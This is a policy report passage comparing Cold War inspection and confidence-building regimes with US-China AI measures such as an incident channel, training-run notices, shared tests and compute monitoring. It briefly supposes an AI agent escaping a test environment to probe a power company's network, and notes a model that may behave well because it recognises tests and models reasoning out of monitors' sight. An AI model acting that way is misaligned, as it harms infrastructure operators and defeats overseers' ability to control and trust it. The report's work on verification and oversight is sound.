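The Open Skies Treaty still exists, but without the United States and Russia (then the Soviet Union), the two countries Eisenhower had in mind. The United States left on 22 November 2020. Janes reported that it objected to Russian restrictions on flights near Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia, and on the use of a refuelling airfield in Crimea. The treaty bars flights within ten kilometres of a border with a country outside it. SIPRI explains that Russia applied this rule because it considered the two regions independent, which the United States and other members did not accept. Disputed borders had again become an obstacle to inspection. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also lists Russian limits on flights over Kaliningrad and Moscow.

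The Biden administration decided in May 2021 not to rejoin the Treaty on Open Skies. Russia's withdrawal took effect on 18 December 2021, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. Graef counts 34 members before the US and Russia withdrew, which leaves 32.

The Vienna Document broke down more gradually. In 2021 Russia ignored a Ukrainian request to explain military activity near the border, as described in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023). In early 2022 it stopped accepting inspections and visits, citing the pandemic, and on 24 February it invaded Ukraine. The Soviet control posts had been meant to detect an attack much like this one, in which an army massed for months before it moved. Commercial satellites photographed the build-up and the American government warned of an invasion, but many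 European governments doubted that it would happen.

In March 2023 Russia confirmed that it would not send the annual data on its armed forces, though it did not renounce the Vienna Document, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Fifty countries had sent their data by February. A Russian diplomat told TASS that other states had defaulted first, citing a Czech suspension towards Russia in July 2022, and that Ukraine's armed forces might use the information. The concern about Ukraine is hard to dismiss in wartime, even though Russia started the war. In June 2025 the Russian delegation to the OSCE, the 57-state organisation that oversees the document, acknowledged that it had received three requests in a month to explain why it had sent no data for 2024.

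For most of the other members the system still works. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) describes it as applicable to all 57 states. But the system no longer lets its members observe the army that most of them worry about. The treaties that combined inspection with limits have fared worse. The United States left the intermediate-range missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it, and Russia left the conventional forces treaty in 2023. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

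Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report from November that European diplomats were ready to discuss reviving Open Skies and limits on some missile deployments. Yulia Zhdanova, who heads Russia's arms control delegation in Vienna, responded to the general idea in early December. In RIA Novosti's *Запад должен преодолеть блоковое мышление, заявила Жданова* (2026), she said that reviving arms control and confidence-building measures was not currently a goal in itself for Russia. She wanted the West to abandon "bloc thinking" and follow the example of the Soviet troop withdrawal from Central and Eastern Europe. The next day, RT's *Дипломат Жданова назвала невозможным диалог о контроле вооружений с Европой* (2026) quoted her as ruling out any substantive talks on conventional arms until the "root causes" of the crisis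 were gone.

The Soviet delegation had also wanted foreign troops to leave before it would open much territory to inspection. Zhdanova did say that Russia would discuss security with individual European countries, according to Sputnik's *Russia Ready to Discuss Security Issues With European Countries on Bilateral Basis* (2026), published on 6 December. Such talks could produce new hotlines or notification agreements, but restoring the Vienna Document or Open Skies would also require the other members.

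## What does the conference suggest about confidence-building between states on AI?

Like the United States and the Soviet Union after 1958, the United States and China have started with a way to send each other messages. In September 2026 they announced a communication channel for AI incidents, which some commentators likened to the Cold War "red telephone", according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

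In their 2021 paper *AI and International Stability*, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed rules for autonomous weapons modelled on a Cold War agreement that succeeded, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which was meant to keep American and Soviet warships from provoking or colliding with each other. This report's own comparison of that agreement with the failed 1958 conference suggests four questions about any proposed measure: do the governments agree on its subject, would it expose secrets worth more than the reassurance it gives, has either side tied it to a wider demand, and could a government try it at home first?

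### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council staff and Seth Center, a State Department technology envoy, led the American side. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

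The two governments published different accounts. The White House said the delegations compared their approaches to AI safety and risk, and that the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation objected sternly to American restrictions on Chinese AI and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. The restrictions included export controls on advanced chips. American officials had told reporters beforehand that these controls were not up for negotiation.

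This looks much like 1958, with one side wanting to discuss technical risk and the other raising a grievance that the first had ruled out. But China does not seem to have made its grievance a condition for agreement. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the chip controls were still in force. The Geneva talks had no second round before Biden left office, so it is hard to say how much progress the officials could have made.

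### From Beijing to Shenzhen, 2026

Donald Trump and Xi took up the subject again at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a planned protocol on best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also thought the United States had to keep its lead in AI, and believed China wanted to talk because of it. Chinese state media and commentators said instead that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, Asia Times (2026) reported.

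Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the teams discussed AI as well as the economy and trade. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials who also negotiate tariffs can easily trade a concession on AI for one on another issue, but they are less suited to comparing safety test results.

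Four days later, Xi told Trump at the White House that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He wanted them to work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). In the same conversation, he asked the United States to oppose Taiwanese independence, calling this a foundation for strategic cooperation.

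During the visit, China and the United States agreed on a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and on the incident channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which use different names for the subject. The Chinese text uses "AI", while the American one uses "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for the technology. The two terms appear to cover the same technology, so the difference probably matters little unless someone later argues that the channel is only for systems more capable than people. Kuznetsov and Foster had a more serious disagreement in 1958, over whether they were "preventing" surprise attack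 or "reducing" its danger.

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the United States expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

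Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The dispute over chips was still unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). There appears to be no public account of what the November session of the AI dialogue achieved or whether officials held it on time.

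### The incident channel

Suppose an AI agent, a model that can operate computers by itself, escapes an American company's test environment and starts probing a Chinese electricity company's network. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American IP addresses and cannot tell whether the American government is behind it.

For the channel to help, the company first has to notice the escape and tell its government. Officials then have to establish what happened, decide to admit it, and send a message that the Chinese side can authenticate. Someone in Beijing has to get that message to the engineers and send back an answer. Each step takes time, and the first depends on a company that may prefer to keep quiet.

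The message also has to be believable, because a government that had ordered an attack could send the same denial. Suppose the Chinese government thinks attack and accident are equally likely. If 95% of governments would deny an attack after an accident, and 80% of attackers would too, a denial lowers the chance of an attack only from 50% to 46%. A message that tells the engineers how to block the agent is much better evidence of an accident, because it would ruin a real attack. If 90% of governments would send one after an accident and only 10% of attackers would, the chance of an attack falls to 10%. The figures are invented, but they suggest that the two sides should agree in advance on the technical details an alert will contain.

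The public statements do not go that far. Berkowitz found it unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models, but the governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

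An alert would reveal at least that a company had lost control of a model capable of breaking into a power company. But the sender would choose what to disclose, whereas the Soviet government in 1958 could not have chosen what a resident inspector saw. Neither government has announced political conditions for using the channel. Each can also rehearse its own part in the exchange, and probably needs to. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gave large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even 24 hours would be too slow for the power company.

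### Notice of large training runs

Governments could announce the largest AI training runs in advance, as the Helsinki signatories announced large military exercises. A training run is the long computation in which a developer produces a model from data. The governments would agree on a size threshold, usually measured in arithmetic operations. Developers would tell their own government before starting a run above it, and that government would notify the others.

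A common estimate of the operations in the main stage of training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model, called parameters, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations. It would escape a threshold of $10^{26}$, but doubling the data would bring it over. If 100,000 chips each perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, they reach $10^{26}$ in 29 days. The 42 days' notice that European armies give for exercises would be longer than the run.

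The more useful such a notice is, the more it reveals.

| Item in the notice | How it might reassure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | A strong new model is less of a surprise | The pace of the developer's work |
| Number of operations | The other side can judge whether the run is unusual | Roughly how much computing power the developer has |
| Location | The other side has somewhere to look | A place to sabotage, or to search for smuggled chips |
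| Training method | Experts can assess the dangers better | Commercial secrets |
| Safety tests planned | The developer has a plan for finding problems | Fairly little |

The second and third rows would be especially awkward for China. American export controls are meant to limit how many advanced chips Chinese developers can use, so a truthful notice would help American officials see how well the controls were working and where to tighten them. Soviet leaders had a similar reason to keep inspectors away from their few missile bases. China could reasonably ask for the controls to change before it supplied the information. The United States has a different worry, that giving notice before training a much larger model might lead China to speed up its own work.

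Governments can at least collect the information from their own developers. An order that Biden signed in October 2023 required American developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act set a threshold of $10^{25}$ and gave developers two weeks to notify the European Commission. It is harder to tell whether another state could detect an unannounced run, and whether the run's size would be a good guide to what the model can do. Bessent did not include notification among the subjects he listed in November, which is unsurprising given what it would disclose.

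### Shared tests and safety institutes

Bessent's "best practices" for evaluation most resemble the test-detection talks of summer 1958, where shared data settled some of the arguments. AI researchers can produce such data without waiting for an event like a nuclear test.

Two states could start with a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download. Both run the same tests on it and compare scores. If one team gets 52% and the other 61%, they look for the reason. Perhaps one allowed the model more attempts, or translated the questions badly. Once their results agree, each state can apply the method to its own private models and decide separately whether to publish the scores.

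The American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, ran an exercise of this kind on Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 in November 2024. China did not belong to the international network that organised it. In February 2025 several Chinese research institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which could serve as a counterpart to these institutes.

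Such work exposes few secrets if it uses only public models and harmless questions. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is more sensitive, because a good test would contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that had seen the questions could train its model to look safe. The two sides could instead share their methods for designing and scoring tests while keeping the questions secret.

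A state could also benefit from teaching a rival how to contain its AI models, much as Schelling argued it could benefit from improving a rival's warning system. The United States and China would each be safer if the other's developers could stop their agents from escaping. But some containment techniques might also make models more useful, so American officials who want to protect their country's lead would have to decide which ones to share.

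A state can use evaluations of a rival's AI models to discredit them. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American safety institute, published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The center criticised the models' security and their repetition of Chinese government positions, and the commerce secretary cited the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The tests may well have been sound, but a Chinese official deciding whether to hand over a model for joint evaluation would remember how the Americans had used them.

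### AI in nuclear command

In the Lima statement of November 2024, the United States and China agreed on a narrow subject, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It did not require either side to reveal anything or to settle the argument over chips first. The United States had adopted much the same rule for itself in its 2022 nuclear policy, so it was asking China to accept a rule that Americans already followed.

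Nobody can check it, though. An inspector would have to examine the software and procedures a government uses to order a nuclear strike, which are among its most valuable secrets. Schelling had seen the same obstacle to agreements about warning systems.

The Biden-Xi statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI might still sort the radar data, estimate the chance that an attack is real and recommend a response. A leader who had ten minutes to decide and saw a single recommendation, presented as near certain, would still be in control in the sense that Biden and Xi affirmed. The same software might also help by processing sensor data faster, which would give the leader more time to think.

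Governments could also agree never to launch on a computer's assessment alone and to have officers confirm every alarm from a separate source. Each side could practise this by itself. The planned military memorandum would be a natural place to add a promise to call the other side before acting on a doubtful alarm.

### Should technical talks come before political agreement?

Experts can meet without committing their governments and find out which proposals are physically possible before politicians argue over them. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the American and Chinese governments still see practical value in communicating about AI, even though their rivalry over chips and advanced models has not eased. The Lima statement and the incident channel support this, since the governments would have neither if they had waited for a settlement on export controls.

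Technical talks also introduce to each other the people who may later have to deal with an emergency. An engineer in Beijing is more likely to act quickly on an alert from a colleague who has run the same tests and describes failures in the same terms.

The case against begins with Killian's problem, that experts cannot judge inspection until somebody has chosen the rule it is meant to enforce. AI experts asked to design notification of training runs would soon face the same problem. The right threshold would depend on whether the purpose was to avoid surprises, enforce a limit or slow everyone down. Scientists cannot choose the purpose, and a delegation without authority to discuss limits could easily spend five weeks on the wrong design.

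Talks can also make a problem look as if somebody is dealing with it, which worried the officers around the Joint Chiefs in 1958. With AI, a government might point to its hotline when asked why it has no rules for dangerous models. Trump's objections to global rules make that a fair concern, though his objections long predate the hotline and would probably exist without it.

The 1958 conference suggests dividing the agenda. Experts can start now on subjects such as what counts as an escaped model or why two laboratories get different scores, because they do not need to know how many chips each country may own to agree on these. Governments should decide the purpose of training-run notices before experts work on them, and must decide the purpose of any limit on development first.

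Placing AI inside the trade talks puts this division at risk. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected new American chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to strain the relationship. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Neither government has said that the incident channel depends on the truce, but a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson described the AI dialogue as integral to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That wording is loose enough for China to cite it if it suspends the dialogue over chips or Taiwan. Officials could reduce the risk by having engineers staff the channel permanently and test it every week, regardless of the trade talks.

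### Where the comparison fails

In 1958 the governments owned the bombers and missiles they were discussing. Today private companies build most advanced AI models, and a government may know little about a model until its developer reports it. An American promise to notify China of training runs would therefore need a law or a voluntary arrangement that companies kept to. Companies also guard secrets from competitors and foreign governments, and a notice sent to Beijing might reach a Chinese competitor. But AI companies' staff publish research, change jobs and sometimes speak publicly about risks, which Soviet missile engineers could not do.

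Hydrogen bombs have almost no peaceful use, but the same AI model may help a hospital, a bank and a military planner, and the chips that trained it may be used the next month to answer customers' questions. While keeping bombers off forward airfields would not have affected civilians, a comparable rule for data centres could interrupt services that people use every day. Governments would therefore have to limit the rule to particular uses or particularly dangerous abilities, which are harder to define than a bomber's location.

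The negotiators of the 1950s could also argue over where to draw an inspection zone on a map. Moving the edge of the European zone from the Soviet frontier to Minsk would have exposed a definite set of bases. AI development and use are not tied to territory in this way. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia, and an American one can serve customers on every continent. Sending the weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, would take about 13 minutes over a connection carrying ten gigabits a second. Governments could agree to open certain data centres to inspection, but a finished model could be moved elsewhere.

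## Could inspection give early warning of a sudden jump in AI capability?

A capability jump is a large rise in what AI systems can do that happens faster than others can notice and respond. Whether an advance counts as a jump therefore depends partly on how quickly they can do so. A government that can test a new model within a week and repair its networks within a month will face fewer jumps than one that needs a year for both.

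Suppose some measure of capability doubles every $\tau$ months, inspectors visit every $i$ months, and a government needs $m$ months to understand their report and act on it. If the advance begins just after a visit, then by the time the government has acted, the measure has grown by a factor of

$$2^{(i+m)/\tau}$$

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about 1.8-fold between quarterly inspections and tenfold in a year. If a government needed three months to act after an inspection, the horizon would by then be 3.2 times what inspectors had seen at the inspection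 before that one.

Inspectors on a quarterly schedule would already struggle to keep up with ordinary progress. They would also want to know whether progress had departed from its usual trend, and they couldn't tell from one high reading, which may be a single step or the start of a steeper slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and thought the points fitted both, with a step when the company moved to its larger Mythos models and then a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Telling the two apart takes several more models, and so several more months.

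An agreement that defined a jump as a tenfold rise within a year in the length of tasks AI can complete would also treat unequal advances alike. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold rises.

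### Could a jump be decisive?

Governments would worry most about a jump that let one state overpower the others before they could catch up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, on that worry. AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, for instance by cyberattack, so a state that sees a rival bidding for dominance can threaten to disable the rival's project. The paper compares this to mutual assured destruction and says it is describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks on foreign data centres.

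Critics, including the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, soon challenged the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice, but a state relying on sabotage has to recognise a rival's dangerous project and judge how close it is to success in time to stop it. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an observability problem, since spies watching chips and data centres could miss an advance in algorithms.

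People also disagree about whether a decisive lead is possible, partly because they disagree about whether AI that helps build better AI makes a lead grow. METR's study of Anthropic, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If a developer with a six-month lead moved at twice its rival's speed for a year, its lead would grow to eighteen months.

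The doubling might not last. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the study rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold back automated research. But he considers it plausible that the shortage will hold research back later, and he calls a runaway acceleration "far from inevitable".

The other crux is whether a lead in software could defeat a nuclear-armed state. Suppose a state has five missile submarines at sea, and a new AI system gives its rival a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, at least one submarine survives 41% of the time. To be 99% sure of sinking all five, the rival would need a 99.8% chance against each, with a system never tried in war. The rival might do better to attack the communications that carry the order to fire, which Wohlstetter had listed among a retaliatory force's needs. That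 would concentrate the risk of failure in fewer places, but the attacker would still risk losing its cities if the untested software failed.

This makes a decisive jump look harder than its advocates sometimes suggest, but fear of one could itself be dangerous. A government that believed its rival was a few months from such an advantage might consider sabotage or war, even if it was wrong.

### Chips, power and cooling towers

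Chip production roughly limits what a country's own developers can do. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the number of chips each company makes by the chips' performance and estimated that Huawei would produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. But production figures don't show where the chips went or how they are being used.

Satellite photographs can answer part of the first question. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for the research group Epoch AI. AI chips produce a lot of heat, so Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units on and around the buildings. They excluded one of the site's three zones because it had few cooling towers and was therefore unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. They estimated that four buildings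 in the other two zones had 286 megawatts of power for computing equipment.

They also looked for signs that the buildings were in use. In one image, water vapour seemed to hang above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when an object moves during the exposure. Three of the four buildings were probably in use.

The photographs couldn't show which chips were inside. Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and use, and estimated that there were about 105,000 of its 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these have about the same capacity as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity.

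That interval is wide for an inspector. If each H100-equivalent performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the whole site could complete a training run of $10^{26}$ operations in three to eleven weeks. The estimate still shows that Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2, and a government could repeat it without anyone's permission. But a building gives off much the same heat whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

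Photographs of Chinese territory would also miss computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews, a Russian trade site relaying the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, roughly twelve times the Horinger estimate, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Cloud companies could report large foreign customers to their own governments, but a customer might split a project among several accounts or providers.

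### What better algorithms do to physical signals

Even a perfect count of chips would be a poor guide to what a developer can build. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use this figure as their threshold for a frontier model, so inspectors looking only for larger runs would have missed these models.

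Algorithms have improved so quickly that the size of a training run is no longer a good measure of capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the paper, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding $10^{26}$ operations, even without slowing its research. Computing power is perhaps still the most important resource, but much of it goes into experiments and other work outside the final run.

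Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A capability that took $10^{26}$ operations would then need, two years later,

$$\frac{10^{26}}{6^2} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{24}$$

At the chip speed assumed above, the original run would take 100,000 chips 29 days. Two years later, 2,800 chips could match it in the same time. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, they would need about 4 megawatts, one seventieth of the Horinger estimate. A building for that many chips would not stand out in a satellite photograph. Alternatively, Horinger's operating chips could finish the smaller run in a day.

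The sixfold rate may not hold for small runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help only developers with large amounts of computing power. In a hypothetical example, a technique makes a large run four times as efficient but a small one only 1.1 times as efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained very small models, using up to $10^{19}$ operations, on each year's public data and methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

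At that slower rate, the original capability would still need $2.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations after two years, ten times as many as in the first calculation. This gap is a serious problem for anyone setting an inspection threshold. Patel and Han's result poses another problem, because developers can improve a collection of text without building extra cooling towers that inspectors could see.

Kaplan's disclosure started an argument about arms-control schemes for AI. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried that it was "really bad news" for agreements based on monitoring computing power, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered only "most" Claude models, so the strongest could have used more computing power. He guessed that a developer with the newest methods would still need about $10^{26}$ operations to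 match Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. If he is right, monitoring large clusters still helps, but governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and inspecting more sites.

### Testing the models that companies release

A government can test released AI models instead of inspecting the data centers that produce them. Anyone with access to a model can give it a set of tasks and repeat the test when the next model is released. This detects gains from better algorithms and data, which satellite images don't show.

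Inspecting only public models would miss the ones that companies keep to themselves. In November 2026 Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Its strongest public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, as 机器之心 reports. At the trend of 29 points a year that dprkay reads from METR's chart, inspectors relying on public models would start about three months behind.

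Tests are also better at measuring skills like coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's attempts to test judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next takes judgment, so a jump in judgment could matter more for future progress than another rise in coding scores, and it would be harder to detect.

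High scores can raise false alarms too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google reported from their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is a strong objection to using the chart to forecast office work, but a weaker one to using it as an alarm, because a measure can give the wrong level and still show when growth speeds up.

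### Evaluators and staff inside the laboratories

Someone inside a company can see a new model before its release, and perhaps the research that will lead to the next one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers.

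METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. This arrangement is sensible, and somewhat like letting an observer at a 1958 airfield report "unusual activity" without saying how many bombers he had counted. Readers who trust METR learn something important, but a Chinese official who did not trust it would have little to check.

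Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a more regular system. The company plans to admit evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about the same access as its own risk teams. They would track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A sharp rise in the amount of research done by AI could warn of a jump in capability before the more capable model existed. OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators, according to 机器之心.

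Employees are a cheaper source of warning, and a developer can't easily schedule or redact their reports. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers. The chance of a warning depends heavily on how many people work on a project. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently. The chance of at least one report that year is 63% with 200 people, but under 10% with 20. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project may need fewer people, so a report could become less likely just when it would be most useful.

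### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that developers can take even earlier. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text. If it gave probability $p_k$ to the fragment that actually came next at position $k$, its loss over $n$ fragments is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ln p_k$$

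Perplexity is $e$ raised to this power. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options, so lower is better.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss summarises broad ability in one number, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training. Loss may also fall before tests reveal the abilities that follow.

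The published figures show why inspection might help. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Its internal model had reached 0.732 in November. At the newer rate, the loss would fall from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. At the old rate, it would have taken a year and a half to reach 0.70.

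Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it. His main evidence was that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage when developers reward a model for doing tasks well. The table shows four OpenAI models with their capability scores from Anthropic's version of the index, as reported by 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
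|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan also thought developers could easily make their loss look worse. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company could adjust the last part of pretraining to raise it and still sell an equally good model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme case. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it would give some fragments zero probability. They expect auditors to catch anything so crude but are less sure about subtler methods.

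His other worry was that a cap would push companies towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic scored four models for misaligned behaviour, and the scores improved from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the best at recognising tests and may have behaved well for that reason. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down where people can monitor it. Kaplan agrees that this is a risk but considers unrestrained reinforcement learning a greater one.

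These objections weaken the proposal but do not rule it out. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that models with downloadable weights kept improving at about half the usual speed when perplexity stayed fixed. If the same holds for the leading companies, and Ivanov is not sure it does, a cap could at most halve the pace of improvement. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a cap as part of a wider set of limits. Kaplan would keep using loss as an early warning, alongside tests of finished models and measures of how much AI is accelerating research.

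A more basic problem is that foreign inspectors can't measure a model's loss from outside the company. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, so its figures can't be compared with another developer's. Governments would need a shared set of test text that no developer had trained on, and someone inside each company to run it on the right model.

### From watching to limits and protection

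As missiles shortened the warning that observers could give, scientists such as Kistiakowsky gave more thought to limits on weapons and to forces that could survive an attack. Faster AI progress could likewise shorten the warning that inspectors could give. If the doubling time of METR's time horizon fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, the horizon would grow 3.2-fold between quarterly visits and about a hundredfold in a year.

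A waiting period is the closest AI counterpart to the "inhibitors" that the American missile group suggested. Kaplan supports waiting some days before using a newly trained frontier model for AI research, so that evaluators can examine it. Anthropic has also said it will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心. At METR's rate, the time horizon grows by about 30% in six weeks. The delay is modest, but it would give inspectors a period in which they knew what to look for, much as advance notice of military exercises did in Europe.

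Limits on AI can also create the conditions for a sudden jump. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would keep finding better algorithms while a cap on perplexity was in force. If one company broke the cap, or governments relaxed it, capability could rise very quickly as companies put the unused discoveries to work. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict some algorithmic research as well. Schelling had described a related danger, in which a few hidden missiles matter more when the permitted number is low. In AI, a few pages of hidden code might matter in the same way.

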